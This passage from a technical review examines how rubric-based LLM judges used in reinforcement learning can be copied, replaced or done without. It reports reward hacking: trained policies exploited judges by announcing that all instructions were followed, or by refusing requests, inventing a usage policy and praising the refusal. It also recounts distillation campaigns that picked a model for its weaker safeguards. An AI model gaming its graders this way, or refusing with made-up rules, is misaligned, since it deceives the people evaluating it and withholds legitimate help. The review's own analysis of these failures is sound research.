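| After imitation | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
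| o3-mini, prompted | 0.723 |

By this measure, someone who copied the rubrics would get none of the improvement with an untrained Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, but almost all of it with o3-mini, which needs no special training. The human labels mostly brought a weaker model up to the level of a commercial one.

He and colleagues also report that policies exploited the untrained judge more easily, with answers that announced "all instructions are followed". They support this with examples but give no scores for a policy trained with that judge. Their method, RIFL, adds two fixed criteria to every rubric. One penalizes self-evaluation and other odd additions, and the other penalizes answers that break off. Someone who copied the rubric would get these criteria with it. With the trained judge and the extra criteria, the policy's score on the team's own benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, as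 graded by o3-mini.

### Copying the reasoning instead of the rubric

If using the judge itself is impractical, one could ask it for rubrics and give those to a cheaper model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with GPT-OSS-120B as the true standard. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores from 0 to 9, trained policies with those judges, and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

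Judges that learned to give a score without reasoning led to reward hacking: their own scores for the policy rose while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. Giving them rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B had written didn't produce strong policies either. Training judges on GPT-OSS-120B's full reasoning before a round of GRPO worked, but GRPO alone wasn't enough. The two kinds of trained judge had agreed with GPT-OSS-120B about equally well on fixed answers.

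The policies trained with the reasoning judges, though, earned their high scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it and then praising the refusal. GPT-OSS-120B scored these answers highly even though its prompt included a rule against answers written to trick it. GPT-4.1 did too, giving one of the trained policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a win rate of about 90% in creative writing on Arena-Hard. The small judges had reproduced GPT-OSS-120B's standard well enough that a policy trained against them also learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, so anyone who copies a judge faithfully should expect to copy its faults too.

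### Rubrics and judges that keep changing

Some systems revise their rubrics while the policy trains, so a rubric copied halfway through goes out of date. *LegalEvolver* (2026) trains an agent to predict court judgments and rewrites the rubrics after each round of policy training, because the old ones can miss new strategies and mistakes. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), the model proposes rubrics for its own reasoning and is rewarded for meeting them as well as for a correct final answer.

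*EvoLM* alternates between training the policy and training the rubric writer, while a judge with 1.7 billion parameters stays frozen. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also freezes a judge of that size. In *EvoLM*, the writer learned to put more of the answer into its rubrics. Criteria that were only labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and criteria containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. One geometry rubric put 80% of its weight on the maximum area being 144. If the writer miscalculates such a value, the policy learns the wrong answer.

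Training the rubric writer first and then freezing it gave policies that averaged 68.3%, compared with 69.3% when the writer and policy trained together. Keeping the rubrics up to date therefore added about one point in that experiment. The finished writer's rubrics were also useful for other policies, training Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B about a point better than GPT-4.1's rubrics did. The writer's rubrics depend only on the prompt, so someone could have saved them in a file.

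They carried over less evenly to other judges. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2, where most questions have four options and guessing gets about 25%:

| Judge | Rubrics from the untrained writer | Rubrics from the trained writer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, used in training | 26.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7% | 62.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5% | 43.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1% | 28.7% |

The larger Qwen model gained more than the judge used in training, while models from other families gained little or nothing. But on a second test, JudgeBench, Mistral gained 11 points. Training the writer with five small judges at once helped in some combinations and hurt in others. Someone copying the rubric would do well to try a judge from the original family first.

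Training a rubric writer against a judge can also make the rubric text worse. Liu and Wang compared ReVeR's rubrics with ones that experts had written for the same prompts. After the writer was trained with reinforcement learning, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but on instruction-following prompts the rubrics' match with the experts' fell from an F1 of 46.3 to 38.1. The writer dropped some explicit requirements, such as that the response be entirely in Spanish, and added general ones, such as accuracy. The writer got no reward for ties, and general requirements help break them because ReVeR's judge grades them from 0 to 100.

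*EvoLM*'s rubrics became more specific and ReVeR's became vaguer, probably because each rubric writer adapted to its judge. *EvoLM*'s judge could do little more than match text, while ReVeR's could give graded scores. If the writers did adapt this way, how well a rubric works without its judge depends partly on which judge it was trained with.

In other systems the judge's own weights change during training. The generator in *TraceForge* (2026) learns to write reasoning that a critic can't tell from real examples, and over five rounds the critic trains on the reasoning that fooled it. A critic smaller than the generator failed because it learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps and gave the generator nothing to learn from. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), which also trains the judge alongside the policy, found that larger judges consistently learned better rewards.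 *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system whose reward model starts from the judge's weights and improves as the policy supplies better examples. The grading standard in these systems is stored in the judge's weights, and even a copy of the weights would lack anything the judge learned after the copy was made.

### Judges anyone can download

Xu and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Liu and Wang all published the weights of their models, as did *EvoLM*, so anyone can reuse the rubric writer and the judge together from Rubric-ARM, RUBRIC-ARROW or ReVeR. These models have four to eight billion parameters and can be fast. Rubric-ARM graded 100 test prompts in 33.5 seconds, while the versions of RM-R1 took 171 seconds or more. The abstract of *AdvancedIF*, by contrast, announces the release of the benchmark and its evaluation script, but not of the judge trained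 on human verdicts.

Published gradings can partly replace missing weights. Xie and colleagues trained a small probe on GPT-4o's labels for 500 answers, for about $2.43. Liu and Wang released about 30,000 rubrics and 61,000 gradings by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, including the programs it ran. A model with four billion parameters, acting as both writer and judge, averaged 57.0% on their tests before training on this collection and 68.1% after, which closes about three quarters of the gap to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 71.7%.

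## Replacing the original judge or doing without it

Two studies from the summer of 2026 give the strongest evidence that a rubric is worth a lot even without its original judge. One trained a better policy with a very small judge than with a larger one, and the other trained with the rubric and no judge. Both used public rubrics, so someone with a copied rubric and a small budget could do much the same.

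### Three ways to read out a verdict

Xie and colleagues gave small Qwen3 models a question, an answer and one criterion, and compared three ways of getting a verdict from the same model:

- **Generative:** the model writes its verdict, as an ordinary prompted judge does.
- **Log-probability:** the code compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.
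- **Probe:** the code ignores the model's words and reads its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model.

For the probe, the code takes the hidden state $h$ at the last word fragment of the prompt, from one of the model's layers, and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model itself never changes. Only $w$ and $b$ do, and they learn to predict GPT-4o's verdicts. The reward is the weighted average of these probabilities over the rubric's criteria.

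The team tested all three on 300 science questions that the probes had not seen, with two answers each. The table shows macro-F1 against GPT-4o's verdicts:

| Model size | Generative | Log-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

When the 1.7B model wrote its verdicts, it did worse than random guessing, which would score about 0.5. But its hidden states contained enough information for a probe, a simple classifier, to match GPT-4o most of the time. Most of the errors in the written verdicts were false positives, where the model credited a criterion that GPT-4o did not. These made up 33.7% of all written verdicts, compared with 6.7% of the probe's. For example, one answer said only that stars release energy by fusing hydrogen into helium,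 and the model credited it with meeting a criterion that also required an explanation of how mass becomes energy. The probe more often refused criteria that GPT-4o credited (9.0% of verdicts, against 4.2%).

The probe's advantage depends on the task. On a second dataset, where GPT models wrote most of the answers to be deliberately good, bad or mixed, the 8B model's written verdicts were nearly as accurate as its probe's (88.8% against 91.4%). Fine-tuning the 1.7B model to write verdicts raised its accuracy on that dataset from 51.8% to 90.2%, above its probe's 87.5%. On the science questions, the same fine-tuning brought its macro-F1 to only 0.708.

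### Training with a probe

Xie and colleagues then used the probes as judges in GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science prompts from the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, changing only the judge, and had GPT-4o grade the policies on 100 other prompts:

| Training judge | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
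| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B generative | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The 8B generative judge took 25.0 hours of judging time and the 1.7B probe took 2.3, a ratio of 10.7. Using the probe shortened the whole run by only 21%, because judge calls ran in parallel and the policy still had to generate its answers.

The 8B probe was the most accurate on fixed answers but trained the worst policy. By step 800 it gave almost every answer full marks. The team examined eight groups of four answers and found that the probe's average reward was 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 within groups. GRPO magnifies even differences that small, so the policy was probably learning from noise. One of the policy's answers contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it zero. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*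 (2026), which uses probes to train a model that writes tasks, warns of the same problem and measures the variance of the rewards on the starting policy's output before training. That check takes little compute, but it might have missed this case if the 8B probe's rewards became this uniform only during training.

The policy trained with the 1.7B probe may also have been learning to write answers that the probe overrated. The probe's average reward in the sampled groups was 0.911, while GPT-4o gave the finished policy 0.643. For the 8B generative judge, the figures were 0.706 and 0.594. These gaps are rough, because the rewards come from only 32 answers per judge and the prompts differ from those in the final test. The paper doesn't show what longer training would have done.

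### How much depends on GPT-4o

The probe had an advantage because GPT-4o both supplied its training labels and graded the policies. The generative judge was an untrained model whose macro-F1 against GPT-4o was only 0.609. The comparison therefore shows that a small judge trained on the final grader's labels can beat a larger judge that agrees poorly with that grader. Whether the small judge can replace a good one is untested, because no run used GPT-4o or another strong model as the training judge.

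The team ran several other checks:

- **An answer key.** On GPQA Diamond, the probe-trained policy got 38.8% and the base model 33.5%. This doesn't depend on GPT-4o's opinion of the answers, but in the tests by Liu and colleagues the same base model got 37.0%, so much of the gain could come from the test's set-up.
- **People.** In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, an annotator preferred the trained policy 72 times and the base model 6 times. The annotator was a member of the research team and could see the reference answer and the titles of the criteria.
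- **Another domain.** A probe trained on science labels scored 0.718 on medical answers, against 0.782 for one trained on medical labels. GPT-4o again supplied the correct verdicts.
- **Other models' answers.** When the team added answers by Mistral and OLMo models to the test set, the 1.7B probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741.
- **Another grader.** GPT-5 agreed with 85.3% of GPT-4o's verdicts on a set of fixed answers. It did not grade the trained policies.

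The human preferences are strong evidence that the probe improved the base model. Its win over the 8B generative judge is much less certain, because the comparison used only one run per judge and 100 prompts, the intervals overlap, and all the verdicts came from GPT-4o.

For someone copying a rubric, the choice of labels matters more than the choice of small model. Here the labels came from a model anyone could pay to use. If a company's judge is private, the copier would have to get labels from another model, and the probe would learn how that model applies the rubric.

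### Training without a judge

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, start from the fact that a model writes much better answers when it can see the rubric. Shown the rubric, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 33 to 78 points on medical prompts and from 38 to 73 on science prompts. Across four Qwen models, the gain was 43 to 46 points in medicine and 31 to 35 in science. Their method trains the model to write more like this when it can't see the rubric:

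1. Make two copies of the base model. One, the teacher, stays frozen. The other, the student, is the policy.
2. Give the student only the prompt and have it write one answer.
3. Give the teacher the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer. At each token, record the probabilities the teacher would assign to the next one.
4. Adjust the student so that its own probabilities move toward the teacher's, and repeat with new prompts.

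For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the student minimizes

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}),\; \pi_T(\cdot \mid q, R, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, $q$ is the prompt, $R$ the rubric and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. $D$ is a capped version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

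In the bicarbonate question, once the student has written "in the first four hours, give", 780 might be its most likely next number. The teacher is given the criterion about 150 mEq, so it assigns a higher probability to 150, and the update raises the student's probability of writing 150 at that point. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage, whether or not the token related to the dose.

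The 7B student did better on medical prompts when its teacher saw the raw rubric (peaking at 36.8) than when the teacher saw only an answer that the base model had written with access to the rubric (34.0). A single answer can leave out things the rubric requires.

With reasoning models, leaving the reasoning out of the training loss improved scores by two to four points. The teacher was instructed not to refer to the criteria, but its private reasoning mentioned them in 70% to 73% of medical examples, often by number. A student trained to copy that reasoning would learn to cite criteria it had never seen.

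### Against a weak judge and a strong one

The comparison runs used GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, on the same RubricHub prompts as the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4 graded all the policies. The table shows gains over the untrained models, averaged over the four Qwen models:

| Test | GRPO with GPT-4o-mini | Self-distillation, no judge |
|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medicine | +7.1 | +8.8 |
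| HealthBench | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| Medical average | +5.9 | +6.1 |
| RubricHub, science | +2.9 | +3.5 |
| ResearchQA | +6.1 | +6.3 |
| Science average | +4.5 | +4.9 |

The averages are nearly equal, but in medicine the judge-free policies did better on rubrics like those used in training and worse on HealthBench's physician-written ones. Some of what they learned may therefore be specific to the style of RubricHub's rubrics.

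Dropping the judge also limited the increase in false medical claims. GPT-5.4 counted the checkable medical claims in the 7B policies' HealthBench answers and labeled the false ones from its own knowledge. The untrained model made about 5 false claims per answer. By step 450, the GRPO policy made 17 and the judge-free policy made 9. A judge that credits false statements rewards the policy for making more of them, which self-distillation does not do. Without a judge, the share of claims that were false still rose slightly, from 30.6% to 35.1%.

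GPT-4o-mini is a weak baseline, because Mahmoud and colleagues had already found it a poor judge on these rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues repeated the 7B comparison with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. In medicine, GRPO with this judge peaked at 36.7 and self-distillation at 36.8. In science, GRPO scored 39.2 and self-distillation 35.9. The rubric text alone therefore gave all of the improvement available with a good judge in medicine, and about half of it in science, where the untrained model scored 32.4.

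A later study found less value in the text alone. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, used the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues and a better judge, Qwen3.8-27B, which had done as well as Claude Opus 5.5 in *JHealthBench-L*. They also tried using the judge and the rubric-reading teacher together. GPT-5.1 graded the results:

| Policy and test | Untrained | Self-distillation only | GRPO only | Both |
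|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, medical rubrics | 34.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 | 46.8 |
| 4B, medical rubrics | 48.6 | 56.1 | 58.4 | 64.4 |
| 1.7B, science rubrics | 47.8 | 49.3 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| 4B, science rubrics | 62.6 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench | 21.9 | 18.8 | 23.9 | 29.3 |
| 4B, HealthBench | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.5 | 42.6 |

On the medical rubrics, self-distillation achieved about three quarters of GRPO's gain. On the science rubrics, it achieved 29% of that gain for the smaller policy and 12% for the larger. On HealthBench, it made both policies worse than before training. Zheng and colleagues trained each policy once and wrote their own version of self-distillation with a different loss, so the implementation may explain some of the gap from the earlier results.

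Both studies found that the rubric text helped more in medicine than in science, probably because many medical criteria state a fact the answer should include, and the teacher only has to repeat it. The teacher is still the base model, so it can't supply a derivation that it couldn't follow. Rezaei and colleagues suggest first measuring how much a base model improves when it sees the rubric, then deciding whether to train this way.

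The combined method did best partly because it removed the teacher in time. Zheng and colleagues stopped self-distillation once its loss had nearly levelled off, after 122 to 171 steps, and continued with GRPO. In a test with two runs from the same checkpoint at step 200, the policy gained 5.1 points without the teacher and 2.9 with it.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, also trained without a judge, using Qwen3-8B. Their policy averaged 70.6 over six tests, compared with 69.6 for GRPO with rubrics. On the science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, however, GRPO scored higher, at 69.9 to 68.6. Gu and Chen's method also requires more than a copied rubric, because it first trains a rubric writer with a teacher that sees reference answers.

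### What the judging costs

Self-distillation saves many judge calls. In the GRPO runs of Rezaei and colleagues, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt in each of five passes through the data, and the judge scored each answer on the whole rubric in one call. That is 80 calls per prompt, or about 1.0 million for a medical run and 1.6 million for a science run. Most of their runs used a single seed, partly because of this expense.

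Judging can also be done on a smaller scale. To demonstrate their Autorubric software, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 321 instruction-following prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. They trained for 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, and made a separate call to the judge for each criterion.

| Training run | Answers judged | Judging |
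|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues, medical GRPO | 1.0 million | 1.0 million calls to GPT-4o-mini |
| Xie and colleagues, 1.7B probe | 25,600 | 3,766 labels from GPT-4o for $2.43, then about 190,000 probe verdicts |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | 12,800 | About 95,000 calls to Gemini 3 Flash for roughly $12 |
| Rezaei and colleagues, self-distillation | None | None |

Having GPT-4o judge all 25,600 training answers would have cost about $125 at the price Xie and colleagues paid for their labels. The probe saved most of that, but a developer who can afford the GPUs for such a run can probably afford $125. The saving matters more for runs with a million answers, or when a developer reuses one probe many times.

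The $12 bought little improvement. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. Step 25 scored highest of ten checkpoints on those same prompts, so picking it inflates the gain. When the team generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, which could easily be chance. With so few prompts, a longer run would probably not have helped with any judge.

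Prices have since fallen further. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. One, Jev, graded 5,003 criteria for $0.063, about a tenth of the price per verdict in the Autorubric run. The other, Perplexity's Decider, has open weights. Three fast, low-priced language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as these two. On HealthBench answers, Jev agreed with physicians 77.1% of the time and the Decider 75.4%, while the language models ranged from 70.4% to 79.6%.

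The cheap judges also made the same mistakes as the expensive ones. On the verdicts that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent. A copier who switches to a decision model may therefore keep much of an ordinary judge's behavior, including its faults. Liu and colleagues paired two language models to catch each other's errors, but pairing a decision model with a language model would probably help less. No one has yet reported training a policy against either decision model.

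Cheap judges don't work well for every task. *OSReward* (2026) tests how well judges can tell whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. One pass over the full test set cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, which were right on 69.7% and 67.3% of the hard cases. The best judge costing under $3 was right on 57.0%. At those prices, a frontier judge is too expensive for the millions of verdicts in a large training run.

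### What still requires a strong model

Before training, a probe needs a strong judge to label a few hundred answers. It may need new labels when the subject changes, and the drop on other models' answers suggests it could also need them as the policy changes. Xie and colleagues never updated their probe during a run.

Using an inexpensive commercial judge needs no labelling step, but the judge has to grade every answer in the run. It doesn't have to be the original judge, since *QUBRIC* got similar policies with three reasonably good judges. Another option is to download a publicly available trained judge.

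Self-distillation needs no stronger model for its updates, but the base model must be able to use the rubric well. Someone also has to write the rubric, and for many public datasets that is a strong model. Rezaei and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to choose the best checkpoint of each run, which took about 2,700 gradings for the medical run. Mahmoud and colleagues' stopping signal compares the policy's probabilities with and without the rubric. It would be a weaker guide here because self-distillation trains the policy to close almost the same gap. A developer who trains without a judge will therefore probably still want one to decide when to stop.

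## What developers publish, keep back and try to obtain

What developers publish, keep back and try to obtain is also evidence of what a judge model is worth. A company that goes to some trouble to get a rival model's verdicts, or publishes its rubrics but not its judge, presumably expects the judge to be valuable. But companies also act out of convenience, habit and legal caution, and outsiders rarely learn their reasons, so this evidence is much weaker than the results of a training run.

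### DeepSeek and Claude's verdicts

The main case comes from Anthropic's statement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of covertly distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, the smallest of the three campaigns. It said DeepSeek sought Claude's reasoning on a range of tasks, answers to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship, and grading against rubrics, with Claude serving as the reward model for reinforcement learning.

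If this is right, DeepSeek was in the position of someone with a copied rubric: it had the criteria and wanted a judge.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It says the DeepSeek accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and that it traced them to specific researchers through metadata. This evidence is about who sent the requests, and the statement's one sample prompt is about data analysis, not grading. The statement doesn't include the underlying records.

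Anthropic could see Claude grading answers, but probably not what happened to the grades afterwards. DeepSeek could have used them as rewards during training, as labels for a judge of its own, or as a check on a judge it already had. DeepSeek already knew how to build a judge. Its researchers introduced DeepSeek-GRM in 2025, and its technical report on V3.2, from December of that year, describes a generative reward model with separate rubrics for each prompt. If DeepSeek wanted Claude's grades as well, it may have thought they were better than its own judge's or just wanted a second opinion.

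None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. China's Commerce Ministry later responded to similar accusations about Moonshot. It flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. In September, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the ministry had called a wider set of American accusations groundless. The published parts of these replies don't address grading.

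Most critics attack Anthropic's motives or wording, not its account of the traffic. TechInformed quotes Erik Cambria, a professor of AI in Singapore, who called the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation "often blurry", and Austin Horng-En Wang of the research organization RAND, who suggested that Anthropic published when it did partly to build a case against selling chips to Chinese companies. Anthropic supports such export controls, and its statement argues for them. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a skeptical public reaction, partly because Anthropic had itself paid authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its training data. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who called that accusation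 an attempt to hold back China's progress. Tian is a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic later accused too.

Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary whose title calls the founders of Chinese AI companies politically foolish, raises another objection that matters more for rubrics. It argues that Anthropic uses "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking a contract, creating fake accounts, and secretly forwarding users' requests. The term fits grading even less well, because a policy trained on Claude's verdicts isn't trained on Claude's own answers. It learns what Claude gives credit for, not how Claude writes. Researchers routinely train on Claude's verdicts and say so openly. In *QUBRIC*, for example, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a training judge, alongside others.

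American agencies have since backed the general accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists nine kinds of capability and data that DeepSeek extracted, including legal work, creative writing and agentic functions, but grading isn't among them. The list may be incomplete, and its dates are imprecise. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but both came out later that year.

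### How far 150,000 exchanges would go

The number can at least be compared with what known projects needed. For *QUBRIC*, Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, which makes 61,440 answers. A sample of 50 training prompts had about five criteria each, and the judge graded each criterion in a separate call. One run therefore took roughly 300,000 calls, before counting the general criteria that applied to every prompt. The other counts below come from projects discussed earlier:

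| Project | Verdicts or calls | Covered if all 150,000 exchanges were grading | Covered if one in ten was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the small probe of Xie and colleagues | 3,766 | 40 times over | 4 times over |
| Gradings published by Liu and Wang | 61,000 | 2.5 times over | 25% |
| Training run by Rao and Callison-Burch | 95,000 | 1.6 times over | 16% |
| One *QUBRIC* run | 300,000 | 50% | 5% |
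| Medical run by Rezaei and colleagues | 1.0 million | 15% | 1.5% |

So even if all the exchanges had been used for grading, there would have been too few to judge a large training run. But they could easily have been enough to train a small judge, since one in forty would have supplied as many labels as the probe needed.

We can't tell from this arithmetic what DeepSeek was doing. Anthropic hasn't published the share of exchanges that involved grading. Exchanges and verdicts also don't match exactly, because one exchange might contain a single verdict or a whole rubric's worth. DeepSeek could also have bought verdicts from other providers, or used Claude on a small sample to check whether its own judge agreed with Claude.

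### Claude as a judge in later campaigns

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named two more companies that had used Claude to grade. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models and is known abroad as Z.ai, had Claude judge model outputs and score and filter training data. Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of some answers as part of a campaign of over 400,000 requests.

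In one project, Zhipu wrote cybersecurity challenges, collected solutions from the leading model of an American company other than Anthropic, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions. It had first tried Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff switched to Opus 4.6 because they considered its safeguards weaker. Their choice is therefore weak evidence that they thought Opus 4.6 was the best judge.

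Grading seems to have been a small part of the traffic. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over 3 million exchanges made during ten days of June, most of which cleaned up reasoning text that Zhipu had already extracted. The largest campaign, by Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges in about three months and targeted Claude's written reasoning. DeepSeek made over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July. At that rate, it would have reached its entire total from the February statement in about four hours. In its account of the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic describes extracted reasoning and forwarded user requests but does not mention grading.

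The volume of traffic is weak evidence that these companies valued Claude's reasoning far more than its verdicts. Training a model to reason takes a great many long examples, while a few thousand labels can be enough to train a small judge. A company could get most of what it wanted from Claude as a judge while adding little to the total traffic.

### What gets published

HealthBench is the most complete release, because OpenAI published the judge's name and prompt along with the rubrics. But HealthBench is a benchmark, which is of little use unless other people can compute the same scores. A company has no such reason to publish a judge it uses only for training, so its silence about that judge isn't strong evidence that the judge is valuable.

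OpenAI published 220 tasks from GDPval, its 2025 benchmark of professional work, but offered the automated grader as a service on its website, so people could get verdicts without getting the judge model. DeepSeek disclosed even less about its grading. Its V3.2 report describes the reward model in one sentence, and the company released the finished model's weights but not the rubrics or judge used to train it.

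In *QUBRIC*, Zhang and colleagues name their judges and print the core of the grading prompt, including some rules for borderline answers. For example, the judge should accept "SA/V ratio" for "surface-area-to-volume ratio" but should not credit an idea it can find only by filling in gaps in the answer. The paper's shopping benchmark and its 200 test queries remain proprietary.

The shopping results show how much can depend on a few criteria that a copier might not get. Compared with training on automatically checkable rewards, training on criteria written for each query raised average helpfulness from 54.8 to 69.7, but it also raised the share of duplicate recommendations from 2.8% to 13.2% and the share of invented product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5%. Adding five general criteria aimed at such faults cut those rates to 1.6% and 7.7%, while helpfulness fell only slightly, to 68.8. Someone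 who copied only the query-specific criteria would probably train an assistant that seems helpful but invents product identifiers. The five general criteria are short and easy to copy, but a developer has to know they are needed.

Among the projects covered so far, academic groups have mostly released more than companies. Rubric-ARM and ReVeR released their judges, for example, while *AdvancedIF* announced no such release. Companies may see the trained judge as the valuable part, or there may be more ordinary reasons, such as the legal review a company needs before it can release a model.

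### Leaks, contracts and copyright

Grading instructions sometimes leak. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, had kept confidential project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. The documents included instructions for the people who produce the training data, so even a complete copy would have come without a judge model. Scale quickly disabled public sharing, which shows that it wanted to protect its clients' secrets, but not how useful a rival would have found them.

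Customers who use a hosted judge have to accept the provider's terms. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China. A verdict is an output, so training a rival chatbot on Claude's verdicts would seem to break the rule as clearly as training it on Claude's answers. It's less clear whether the rule covers a small judge trained on those verdicts, because the judge doesn't compete with Claude as a chatbot but may be intended to train a model that does.

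Copyright offers providers much less protection. TechInformed reports that the US Copyright Office affirmed in January 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and that lawyers at Winston & Strawn concluded that an AI company probably doesn't own the copyright in its model's outputs. By the same reasoning, a rubric written by physicians has a better claim to copyright than one generated by a model, and models generated many of the rubrics in these experiments. Without copyright, providers have to rely on their contracts. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three companies when Lichtenberg wrote, the day after the February statement.

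Legal and political risk can also lead a company to avoid a judge it would find useful. According to Huxiu, ByteDance bans distillation because it learned from TikTok that a commercial dispute can become a matter of national security. The ban therefore doesn't show how much ByteDance values Claude's outputs.

### When a hosted judge changes or disappears

A developer who depends on a hosted judge can lose access to it when the provider retires the model. Zhang and colleagues graded several of their main tests with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since retired. For later experiments they switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to grade the comparison models again. They warn that the new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

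The table shows the size of the change on two tests. For PLawBench, the test of Chinese legal work, it compares the policy before and after *QUBRIC* training. For shopping, it compares a policy trained only on general criteria with one trained on both general and query-specific criteria.

| Test and grader | Weaker policy | Stronger policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLawBench, Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.97 | 62.82 | 8.85 |
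| PLawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.1 | 41.3 | 4.2 |
| Shopping, Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.65 | 67.81 | 9.16 |
| Shopping, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.40 | 68.28 | 10.88 |

On PLawBench, the newer judge's scores were 17 to 22 points lower than the older judge's, and the gain from training shrank by more than half. A reader who compared the new score after training (41.3) with the old score before training (53.97) would wrongly conclude that training had made the model much worse. On the shopping test, the same change of judge moved the scores by little more than a point. The shopping judge followed a guideline written by experts, which may have helped, but PLawBench also has rubrics, so detailed instructions don't guarantee stable scores. The only way to find out how much a change of judge affects the scores is to grade the same answers with both judges while both are still available.

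When a judge model is retired, the developer also has to recalibrate training for the next version and can't repeat an old run exactly. HealthBench has the same weakness. Its published judge, GPT-4.1, is a hosted model, so outsiders can reproduce its grades only while OpenAI serves it.

Someone who uses a hosted judge covertly also has to worry about altered verdicts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to change their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the outputs are worth less. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards with a similar aim. Neither describes tampering with grades, but it's easy to work out what that would do. If a provider flipped each yes-or-no verdict with probability $f$, the judge's Youden index would fall from $J$ to

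$$J' = (1-2f)\,J$$

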